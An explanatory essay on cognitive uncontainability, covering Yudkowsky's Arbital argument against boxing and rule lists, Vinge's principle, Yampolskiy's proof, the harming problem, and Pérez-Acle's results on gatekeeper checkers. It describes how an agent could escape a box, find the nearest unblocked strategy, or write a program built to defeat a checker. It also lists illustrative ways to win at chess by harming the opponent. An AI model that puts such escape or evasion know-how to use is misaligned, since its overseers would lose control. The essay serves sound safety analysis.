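# Cognitive uncontainability: whether people can list in advance what a smarter agent might do

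## What cognitive uncontainability means

In AI safety theory, an agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the idea in 2015 on Arbital, a wiki that covered mathematics and AI alignment. He also argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would be uncontainable in the real world. If he is right, that is a problem for two common proposals for keeping such an AI safe, because both depend on somebody having worked out beforehand what the AI might try. One is boxing, which means confining the AI to a computer with restricted channels to the outside. The other is giving it a list of forbidden actions,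 or a list of the only actions it may take.

The standard example, from *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), is a powerful chess program playing a human novice. The program is uncontainable on the board, because the novice can't imagine everything it might do there. But he can easily contain it in the wider world, where he knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. He can be confident of this without being cleverer than the program, because he knows it can only output chess moves.

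So whether an agent is uncontainable depends on who is watching and on the domain. A grandmaster can follow more of the program's play than the novice can. *Cognitive domain*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts Arbital's text, describes a domain as the class of problems an agent is reasoning about. In its example, a robotic car as a whole works in the domain of driving safely and legally through a city, while the part that plots the route works in the domain of finding efficient paths through a graph. When discussing uncontainability, a domain also includes the actions available to the agent and the causes those actions work through.

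The name is slightly misleading, because "containing" an AI usually means locking it up. Here it means being able to think of everything the AI might do. An AI can be contained in one sense but not the other. A chess program on a computer with no network connection is securely confined, but its next move may still baffle the people watching. The owner of an Internet-connected thermostat can list everything it does, even though it isn't confined. The two senses are connected only when someone has to design the confinement, because the designer has to think of ways the AI could get out.

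The definition also has two halves, and one can hold without the other. Nobody can list all the plans of a strong chess program, but even a beginner knows that it will never give checkmate with a lone king. Knowing such a limit lets people make a sharp prediction without listing strategies. Much of the later disagreement is about how many such limits exist outside games.

### Two routes to it, and a stronger form

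An agent is usually uncontainable because it is smarter than the people watching. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. This is Vinge's principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky adds that an AI less competent than a human overall could still surprise people if it searched a part of the space of strategies that humans handle badly, even though its strategies were worse on the whole. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. This makes the idea easier to test, because researchers can check whether designers fail to foresee what their programs do without waiting for a superintelligence.

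In strong cognitive uncontainability, people also lack the knowledge to see why the agent's plan would work. A medieval householder could understand cooling his house by running cool river water past the walls. But he would not recognise even the exact blueprint of an air conditioner as a way to cool it, because he doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

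*Strong uncontainability*, as LessWrong describes it, requires that an agent be able to conceive strategies that work through causes the observer cannot model, and that it have options that give it access to those causes. An agent could fail the second requirement by knowing a great deal of unfamiliar physics but having no means of acting on it. When both requirements are met, the observer could hear the whole strategy and still not expect it to work until somebody supplied the missing facts. LessWrong's edit history shows that an earlier version had the observer failing to see the strategy's "expected value", which the editor changed to "efficacy". "Efficacy" is the better word because the question is whether the observer can tell that the plan would succeed, and even a terrible plan can succeed.

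On this definition, a baffling chess move doesn't count as strong uncontainability. A grandmaster may think the move is a blunder, but he knows every rule that makes it good and lacks only the calculation. An agent also can't be strongly uncontainable in every domain, since every agent is containable at tic-tac-toe, at least as long as it can only make legal moves. Where the strong form does apply, Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that, as a result, people may be unable to put any low upper bound on how well the agent could do.

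### Three definitions of a rich domain

Whether people can contain an agent depends heavily on whether its domain is "rich", and the sources disagree about what that means.

The strictest version is on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment. It makes richness a matter of degree, relative to human intelligence, and asks for two things together:

- the space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search it for all the best ones;
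- the known mechanics of the domain don't let people easily place absolute bounds on what could happen or on which goals an agent could reach.

Arbital instead calls a domain rich if more computing power keeps improving, by a little or a lot, on the best solution so far. The third version is in AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?*, written by a team of volunteers and specialists who explain AI safety to newcomers. It has nearly the same two conditions as the Alignment Forum's version but joins them with "or" instead of "and". It gives chess as its example of a space too large to search and geopolitics as its example of a domain without known bounds.

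A few games show how much that one word matters. A game can be considered as a piece of mathematics or as an event in a room. Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, calls the first kind "logical", meaning that the universe consists only of the board and two players, and the rules of the game are the laws of physics. The table applies each definition to three logical games and one ordinary match.

| Domain | Unsearchable *and* without easy absolute limits | More computing power keeps helping | Unsearchable *or* without easy absolute limits |
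|---|---|---|---|
| Logical tic-tac-toe | Not rich | Not rich | Not rich |
| Logical chess | Not rich: unsearchable, but the rules set limits | Rich | Rich |
| Logical Go | Not rich, for the same reason | Rich | Rich |
| Chess against a living opponent | Rich | Rich | Rich |

Tic-tac-toe fails every test. People can learn to play it perfectly, and even a smarter opponent can then do no better than draw. Go has a far larger space of strategies than chess, but the rules of both games strictly exclude some moves. A bishop never leaves the squares of its own colour, and a Go player never puts a stone on an occupied point. Chess against a person passes every test, because the domain then includes the person and the room.

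The verdicts on chess and Go under the strictest definition need some interpretation. Nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position of chess. Read literally, a forced win is a "goal of interest" that people can't easily rule in or out, so logical chess might meet the second condition. Yudkowsky nonetheless rules that logical chess is not rich and real-world chess is. He presumably has in mind limits on what can happen at all, which the rules of chess do set. He also says that one has to go down to logical tic-tac-toe to find an indisputably narrow domain.

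The computing test and the "or" version also classify some problems differently. Arbital describes a landscape with one high peak in a perfectly flat valley, where no feasible computation can find the peak. Guessing a long random password is roughly like this. No person can search the space, so it would seem to be rich on AISafety.info's wording. But a wrong guess gives no hint of where to look next, so a brilliant guesser does about as badly as a dull one. A big space helps a smarter agent only if intelligence makes the search more effective, and only the computing test includes that condition. AISafety.info comes close to it in remarking that any domain where people keep discovering better strategies must be rich.

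The better definition depends on the question. For ordinary uncontainability, it is enough that the space of options is too large to search and rewards intelligence, as it is for a novice playing chess. For questions about boxes and rules, the absence of firm limits matters more, because a guard can rely on a firm limit without having to imagine any strategy. The argument against boxing therefore needs the strict sense of "rich", which requires both an unsearchable space and the absence of known limits. Chess and Go programs provide only limited evidence for that argument, since people cannot search those domains but do know their limits. Applying the evidence to the physical world takes a further step.

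### The claim about the real world

Yudkowsky takes that step with the thesis that almost all real-world domains are rich, or could be for all anyone knows. His reason is that most things in the world are entangled with many other things. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates this with a real game of chess, where a player who wants to win could do any of the following:

- choose a move especially likely to fool this particular opponent;
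- annoy the opponent, or try to cause a lapse of memory;
- bribe the opponent, with candy or with an offer to lose future games;
- drug or shoot the opponent;
- switch pieces while the opponent is looking elsewhere;
- pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated;
- make badly designed circuits behave as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent on the Internet that rearranges the universe to look as though the player had won;
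- achieve whatever winning was supposed to achieve by some entirely different path.

This list is slightly odd evidence, because a person wrote it and so must have been able to think of every particular item on it. It does show that the rules of chess don't limit what can happen in a chess match, and that even a quick list of the options includes shooting and candy. Only the last entry, which leaves a blank, points to strategies that nobody has thought of.

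The same reasoning produces a scale of domains, starting with the narrowest. On the Alignment Forum, the scale runs from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess and logical Go to real-world tic-tac-toe, then the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because a real opponent can act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe machine that turns some of its transistors into a wireless transmitter, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the other player in the face. Every game and every computer is a physical object, so a domain stays narrow only as long as the agent can't act outside it.

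Entanglement alone doesn't establish the thesis, though. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, but Arbital concedes in a note that this influence seems useless for control, because an AI presumably couldn't isolate any effect that it could steer. The thesis requires connections that an agent can find and use. Physics guarantees only that connections exist, and how many of them are usable is an empirical question.

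"Almost all" is vague, and Yudkowsky offers a more precise claim. He proposes that people should give at least a 1/3 probability that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a provability oracle, a machine that only reports whether a mathematical statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory. He doesn't derive the figure. The claim is also a good deal weaker than the "almost all" version, since someone who gives two-to-one odds that a particular superintelligence is containable can accept it. But a one-in-three chance that the guards have missed something would be far too high for a safety case if a mistake could do enough harm. The more precise claim is also about something slightly different, namely how likely an agent is to be uncontainable rather than how many domains are rich, and it covers only the ordinary form of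 uncontainability.

### How finished the theory is

These texts are short, and most are unfinished. Yudkowsky posted the main one on 1 July 2015 and last updated it on 16 December 2015, leaving empty brackets where links to unwritten pages would have gone. Much of the argument depends on the thesis about real-world domains, which is the least complete text. After the chess list and the 1/3 figure, it ends in a few notes under the words "Work in progress" and "fill this out". The definition of richness similarly ends in reminders about examples he meant to discuss.

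Nobody filled the gaps on Arbital because the project closed in 2017. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that by February 2025 the LessWrong team had worked with MIRI to move the public content to LessWrong. The team credits Yudkowsky with about a quarter of a million words on Arbital, and it holds edits to the better imported pages to a higher standard, especially when they are in a single author's voice. A reader looking for the full defence of "almost all real-world domains are rich" will find only the claim, one worked example and a to-do list, though this doesn't count against the idea.

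### The argument in steps

The case against relying on boxes and rules lies scattered over several of these texts. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. In a domain too large for people to search, they cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do.
2. An agent that searches hard for ways to reach its goal will use options that its designers did not think of, if such options exist and work.
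3. Almost all real-world domains are rich: people cannot search them, and their known rules set no easy absolute limits on what an agent could achieve.
4. Some causes at work in the world are still unknown to people, and a sufficiently advanced agent could discover some of them and act through them.
5. Therefore a sufficiently advanced agent acting in the real world is cognitively uncontainable (from 1, 2 and 3), and strongly so if 4 is also true.
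6. A box or a set of rules stops only the strategies that its designers foresaw, unless some known limit rules out all the others at once.
7. Therefore nobody should trust a box or a set of rules to hold such an agent, unless its options are so few that its domain is narrow, and people can know that it is.

Premise 1 is the closest to being provable, and it poses no threat on its own, since chess programs routinely satisfy it. Premise 2 makes an unpredictable agent a practical problem for whoever writes the rules. The LessWrong team summarizes what Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy" by saying that an agent told "no murder", if it is really trying, will find the next best thing that nobody thought to disallow. Researchers can test this premise on weak programs as well as strong ones.

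The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least written in its support. Premise 3 could fail if people know more absolute limits than Yudkowsky allows, or if they are already close to the best anyone could do in many domains, so that a smarter agent would find little worth finding. Premise 4 matters only for the strong form. Someone who rejects it, perhaps because physics looks nearly complete at the scales where machines operate, would still have to deal with an agent that combines familiar causes in ways no one expected.

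The exceptions in 6 and 7 mean that boxing could still work. If designers could restrict an AI's options until its domain was as narrow as logical tic-tac-toe, they would not need to foresee what it might do. According to Arbital, the central difficulty for one line of research on oracles, AIs built only to answer questions, is that the domain has to be narrow from the AI's own perspective and the designers have to know this well enough to go ahead. The Alignment Forum recommends that designers be conservative about what counts as narrow, assuming that a smarter agent would look for the tiniest loophole, and that they flag every point where their safety depends on the domain being narrow.

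Yudkowsky doesn't think a designer should be satisfied even then. Arbital's *By Editor*, an index of the wiki, summarises his "omnipotence test", which is whether an AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful and all-knowing. If it would, someone has built a machine with harmful goals that only lacks the means to achieve them, and he thinks a narrow domain is a poor excuse for building it.

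## What can be proved about predicting a smarter agent

The premise that people can't predict exactly what a more capable agent will do is the part of the argument closest to being proved. Two lines of work support it. Vinge's principle is that people can't foresee the exact moves of an agent more skilled than they are. In computability theory, the study of which questions a computer program can answer at all, a fact about programs in general implies that no procedure can separate every harmful program from every harmless one. Both lines of work rule out less than people often think.

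### Vinge's principle

The principle began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recounts this in the passage that opens Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* and concludes that writers face the same problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than our own.

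Chess makes the idea more precise because a game has a winner. If a weak player could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves, she could play equally well by copying them, so a weak player can't foresee them all. Deep Blue's programmers also gave up the ability to foresee its moves by making it play better than they did.

The argument holds only if the predictor is right in almost every position, since anyone can predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. It also applies only where acting well depends entirely on choosing well. A spectator who could predict every punch a heavyweight boxer throws still couldn't throw them himself. So if an agent's advantage is strength, speed or money, the argument gives no reason to think that people can't predict what it will do.

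Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim further, to what people can predict without the aid of a machine in domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes tic-tac-toe. A reader of that page objected that a person with enough paper could work through all of Deep Blue's computations by hand and get every move right. The reader conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, but a second copy of Deep Blue could do it as fast as the first. The principle therefore applies only to what people can work out in their heads. This suits a definition about what people can hold in their minds, but it doesn't show that the moves are impossible to predict by other means.

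An AI that designs its own successor faces the same difficulty, because it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do. In tiling agents theory, the study of this problem, a successor's actions may appear only "inside quantifiers". This means the designer may reason about every action the successor might take, but not about any particular one. People can likewise know that a chess program's next move will be legal without knowing which move it will be.

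### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky had already written about the other half of the idea in *Belief in Intelligence* (October 2008), in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he can predict long before getting into the car that they will arrive. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

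Yudkowsky uses the same idea to explain what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess that either man would play the best move Yudkowsky himself could find. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of who will win. Arbital calls this state Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result.

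Suppose someone playing Deep Blue can guess its next move 60% of the time, with the same chance on every move regardless of what happened before. Her chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is 0.6 to the 40th power, or about 1 in 750 million, yet she can still be 99% confident that she will lose. Even if she guessed each move correctly 99% of the time, she would predict all 40 in only about two games out of three.

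Her forecasts of the moves don't account for her confidence about the result. Arbital shows this with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. On each turn, she writes down a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make. Her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that moves to which she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to her probabilities. In any given position, her beliefs about RandomBlue's next move are exactly the same as her beliefs about Deep Blue's, but she expects to do much better against RandomBlue.

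To see why, suppose that in each position she gives a total probability of 2% to moves that look to her like blunders. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has about a 55% chance of playing at least one of them. So does Deep Blue, if her forecasts are calibrated and the moves are independent. When Deep Blue plays such a move, it has usually found something she missed, so she should become more pessimistic about her chances. When RandomBlue plays one, it is usually just a blunder, so she should become more optimistic.

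Arbital sets this out in terms of expected value. Deep Blue estimates a value for each legal move, such as its chance of winning, and plays the highest. Call the move she expected *x* and the move it actually played *z*. By playing *z*, Deep Blue shows that it estimated

*EU[z] > EU[y]* for every other legal move *y*, including *x*.

*z* was probably much better than she thought, because it had to beat every other move as well as *x*. *x* may also have been worse than she thought. She can't infer any of this from RandomBlue's choice, because RandomBlue never compared the moves.

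This is possible only because she can't calculate all the consequences of the rules of chess. If she could, she would already know which moves win, and she would learn nothing from an odd-looking move. A stronger forecaster would therefore make a stronger RandomBlue. Good calibration is a weak test of understanding. In a position with 20 legal moves, a beginner can give each move 5% and be perfectly calibrated, but a RandomBlue built from those forecasts would play random moves.

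Some readers of the 2008 post thought there was nothing special here. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that you can work out where a pinball will finish from the chances at each bounce, but to predict that Kasparov will win, you have to know that he is trying to win, because the chances of each of his moves aren't enough.

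A better objection was that confidence about an outcome doesn't require a clever agent. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without being able to predict when the heating will come on. That is true, but the thermostat is unpredictable only because the weather is. Anyone who knows the room's temperature can predict what the thermostat will do next, whereas someone looking at the same chessboard as Deep Blue still can't predict its move.

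### The need to know the goal

All these examples simplify the problem by assuming that everyone knows what the agent wants. Deep Blue's programmers built it to win at chess, and the friend has agreed to drive to the airport. If the friend secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss his flight, the friend's skill at navigating would be no reason to expect them to arrive on time.

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum press this point in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. People sometimes argue that there is no need to predict an AI's actions as long as its goals are the right ones. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this usually assumes what it is supposed to show, and they consider what a "goal" might be:

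- It might be a summary of how the system tends to behave, in the sense that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. In that case, nobody can know the goal without first predicting the behaviour.
- It might be something the system picks up in training. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth may really have learned to like red floors, and it may start painting everything red once someone gives it paint.
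- It might be something engineers write into the system directly. This would solve the problem, but they call it a technological fantasy for the kinds of system most likely to lead to general intelligence.

This is a strong objection to using Deep Blue as a model for AI systems that learn their goals in training. Vingean uncertainty sounds reassuring when the goal is to win at chess, but with such systems people may be unable to predict either the moves or the outcome.

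People can still predict some things about a smarter agent. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables were there to carry power efficiently. Similarly, even without knowing an advanced agent's goals, people might predict that it will gather energy and other resources, since resources are useful for almost any goal. This prediction wouldn't reassure anyone that the agent is safe.

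### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned Vinge's principle into a formal claim about superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. He treats this as the same thing as cognitive uncontainability and cites Arbital's page on the subject. His proof takes only a few lines:

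1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person could make the same decisions.
3. That would make the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The contradiction arises only if the person can predict the agent's decisions "precisely and consistently". Strictly, the proof shows that each person would get at least one decision wrong, so somebody who was right 99 times out of 100 wouldn't contradict it. The one they got wrong could be the dangerous one, but the proof gives no reason to think that it would be. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb that he doesn't derive, that surprise grows roughly in proportion to the gap in intelligence between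 predictor and agent.

Step 3 also overlooks some cases. A person could predict a superintelligence by running a copy of it and still not be as smart as it is. The definition also doesn't rule out a thousand people predicting together what none of them could predict alone. A system can be smarter than any person overall without being better at everything, so people could still predict its moves at tic-tac-toe.

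The proof doesn't address limits on what outcomes are possible, and Yampolskiy quotes several people who think such limits exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing agents would be partly predictable from economic rationality. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some processes whose details can only be worked out step by step are still predictable on a coarser scale. None of this conflicts with the proof, because a prediction can be useful without specifying a particular action.

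Yampolskiy's definition is narrower than Yudkowsky's, which also requires that people can't make sharp predictions about what the agent can and can't do. The proof shows that people can't foresee every action, which is the less worrying of the two conditions. Yampolskiy nonetheless concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow, because the proof applies equally to a chess program that can only output moves, and that program is safe even though its moves are unpredictable.

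### The harming problem

Under Vinge's principle, a machine might still predict what people can't. The second line of work is about whether any machine could, and it goes back to Alan Turing's halting problem. Some computer programs eventually stop and others run forever. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, which will happen. If there were such a program, somebody could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program itself would stop, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

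Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this to dangerous AI. They model a superintelligence as a program *R* that receives the state of the world, *D*, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. The "harming problem" is to decide, for any *R* and *D*, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. A solution has to be a procedure that always finishes and is always right. They prove that there isn't one:

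1. Suppose there were such a procedure, called Harm.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* and then runs an instruction that harms humans.
3. Running *T* hurts nobody, because it is cut off from the outside world. So HaltHarm harms humans if *T* stops, and never gets round to it if *T* runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops.
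5. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

The paper defines a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy must first solve the harming problem. The paper assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its language contains at least one instruction that harms humans. On these assumptions, it concludes that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no algorithm can do it.

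The proof of the harming theorem is correct, and results of this kind were already standard. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what a program does for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Whether a program harms humans is such a question, once someone defines harm. So is whether it is superintelligent, which is why Alfonseca and colleagues add that we might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

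The proof is odd evidence about smarter agents because intelligence plays no part in it. HaltHarm is a stupid program that runs *T* and then does something terrible. The difficulty is in predicting whether *T* will halt, and *T* could be a simple search for a solution to an equation. Vinge's principle gets stronger as the gap in intelligence grows, but the halting problem would be just as unsolvable if no program were intelligent.

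Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related criticism using the example of a calculator. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves like a calculator, because somebody could write a program that behaves like one only if some other program stops. Engineers still build reliable calculators, because they choose which program to write. Even if a machine could run any program, its harmful behaviour needn't depend on the outcome of an arbitrary one. Because engineers have this choice, the fact that no procedure works for all programs doesn't imply that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

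Alfonseca and colleagues considered the reply and rejected it for superintelligence. They note that formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, already works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change, they argue, would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input and a fully general programming language. This claim about what people will want from AI is plausible but unproved. They also admit that people run billions of unverified programs every day and are safe for practical purposes, though they think it isn't obvious that this would hold for a superintelligence.

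In the abstract of the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (January 2021), Alfonseca and colleagues argue that "total containment" is impossible. The preprint had "such containment", and the new wording is closer to what they prove. The following month, after the paper had attracted a lot of press coverage, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts that people can still do practical work on the foundations of AI safety.

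Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, defended a stronger reading. He said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that a containment algorithm could inadvertently halt its own operations, and people would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it. He thought this made the algorithm "unusable". But a cautious operator could keep the AI switched off until the algorithm approved it, and reject it if no answer came by a deadline. The operator would reject some harmless programs, but would never run a harmful one just because the algorithm gave no answer.

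Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still suspect that prediction may be impossible even for one particular highly intelligent system. They argue that no intelligent agent can know for certain how its deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. A useful safety checker would have to be simpler than the agent, so the agent could run it on itself and learn the result before deliberating. Since that is impossible, no such checker can exist.

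They present the first step as an intuition rather than something they can prove, and it seems too strong. Someone may not know whether she will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but she can know that she won't choose the plate. Safety might require only knowing what an agent won't do. They accept that an outside observer with enough computing power could predict the choice, so the argument applies only to checkers simpler than the agent.

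### Building only systems that people can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AIs from a restricted class of programs. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, by which they mean that its outputs always satisfy a given "judge" function. But they think engineers could avoid this limit by starting with a few components proved to behave well and combining them in ways that preserve the proof. This would give engineers an endless supply of AIs with the same guarantee.

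They also want every AI to come with a guarantee that it stops. An ordinary neural network already has this guarantee, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input. If the input is *L* bits long, somebody could in principle test all 2^*L* possible inputs, so the question is decidable. Testing them all is hopeless in practice, because even a 38-character message is about 300 bits long, and 2^300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

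They propose a practical filter. The judge examines each output as the network produces it and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless one that it is sure to accept. This guarantees that the combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever happens inside the network, and it doesn't require anybody to predict the network.

But the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues recognise that defining the judge is the main difficulty. If an output is harmful because of its effects in the world, the judge has to account for how the output produces them. Under strong cognitive uncontainability, people don't know how to write that down. A second problem is that a network stops after each output, but an agent built from it may not. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a language model with somewhere to store data can simulate any program. Stopping the whole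 agent would require a limit on how many times it may call the network.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He agrees that people can in principle verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But he objects that an AI able to rewrite itself could become any of an unlimited number of other finite systems, so a guarantee would have to cover all of them. His argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950), which shows that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure, even though anyone can check a given statement in a given finite structure.

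He then asks whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. By applying Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe, he shows that no algorithm can answer this for all systems. He argues that a more capable supervisor wouldn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs verifying. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can be permanently certified as safe.

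This goes further than undecidability alone can justify. Suppose a system may install a new version of itself only if that version passes a simple, strict check, such as a check that it contains no instruction that uses the network. The system can keep changing forever without ever using the network. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such a system has given up some of its generality. That may be right, but then the disagreement is about how much generality a useful AI needs, which computability theory can't settle.

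### Time limits and cautious checkers

Tomás Pérez-Acle of Universidad San Sebastián in Chile gives the most detailed extension of the harming theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). He imagines an AI assistant that submits small programs to a gatekeeper, who must decide from the code whether to run each one. He asks separately whether a checker could confirm every violation of a rule and whether it could confirm every case of compliance. Confirming something here means reporting it eventually, on finite evidence, and never reporting it falsely.

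| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can a checker confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only up to a time limit | Yes | Yes, at about the cost of running the program |

The first row splits the harming problem in two. If a program will perform the forbidden action, the gatekeeper can find out by running it in isolation and waiting. If it never will, waiting can't prove that, because the program could perform the action at the next step. Checking whether a program keeps a secret is harder still. Suppose a program publishes a number when the secret is 0 and has so far published nothing when the secret is 1. It may be leaking the secret, or it may just be slow when the secret is 1. Pérez-Acle shows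 that a checker can confirm a fact about a program's visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour can settle it.

One of his examples is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture implies that it never will, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The code is short and easy to read, and the gatekeeper understands what the program will do at each step, but still can't certify that it is safe.

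A checker can decide whether a program misbehaves within a fixed time, such as an hour, by running it in isolation for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than that on every program. His proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrives before time runs out is wrong. He tested this on eight checkers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran each program for the whole period was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran each program for half the period, were wrong every time about the programs written to defeat them.

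Machines could do the predicting for us, but in the worst case the prediction takes about as many computing resources as running the thing being predicted. Real computers are finite, so every question about them has a computable answer. However, a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, and a checker that is always correct may need on the order of 2^*m* steps. Melo and colleagues had argued informally that checking a computer takes a much larger computer. Pérez-Acle proves the weaker but more exact claim that a checker that is always right about programs using *m* bits of memory needs at least about *m* bits itself.

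The gatekeeper can avoid all this by approving only programs on a list that it can check, and rejecting the rest without judging whether they are safe. Some systems already do this, such as the verifier that decides which extensions may run inside an operating system's kernel. But any such list leaves out infinitely many safe programs. For a given checker, Pérez-Acle can construct one that performs the forbidden action if the checker certifies it, and otherwise does nothing. A sound checker will never certify this program, so the program never acts and is therefore safe.

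How much this matters in practice depends on which programs are being checked. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% performed the forbidden action, and those that did nearly always performed it quickly. A test of 64 steps missed two of them, and a test of 128 steps missed none. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in his test language, his cautious methods could certify 98.2% for this rule, with no mistakes. A cruder list, which approved only models that didn't contain the forbidden action at all, did worse. Among small models with a fixed number of states, it approved 71.9% of the safe ones with three states but 47.3% of the safe ones with five.

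So hard cases are rare among random programs, but any program written to defeat the checker will be one. A superintelligence that wanted to get past a gatekeeper would have a reason to write such a program. It would need to know how the checker works, since the program has to contain a copy of it. Even then, a cautious checker would turn away some harmless programs but wouldn't let a harmful one through.

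All of these theorems make the generous assumption that somebody has specified the harmful act in advance. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harming humans is a single labelled instruction, and they say they are imagining a best case in which people have already written down a perfectly reliable set of control strategies. Pérez-Acle likewise notes that his forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm. The theorems therefore concern whether a program will ever do something named in advance, while cognitive uncontainability is mainly about the things nobody thought to name. A perfect solution to the harming problem would not help people think of those things, and an agent could be uncontainable in Yudkowsky's sense even if every question about every program were decidable.

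## Evidence from games whose rules are fully known

In a game with known rules, a surprising legal move can only come from better search or judgement, because the players already know how every legal move changes the board. Games therefore test ordinary cognitive uncontainability but not the strong form.

### Solved games

Tic-tac-toe has a level of performance that no amount of intelligence can exceed. People can reach that level, so superhuman play is impossible.

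Perfect play is also possible in checkers, but people fall short of it. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta used computers to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The solution is far too big to memorise, so a program that has it can still beat good players with moves they didn't expect. But people now know that no player, however intelligent, can beat an opponent who follows the solution.

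Chess and Go have ceilings too, since both are finite games, but nobody knows how close the best programs are to them.

### Move 37

The best-known surprise in a game is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo played it on 10 March 2016. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a report on the match, describes several creative moves by AlphaGo, including move 37, that surprised the expert commentators.

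Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, says in a Google Arts & Culture exhibit that the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would have played it. He adds that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose it.

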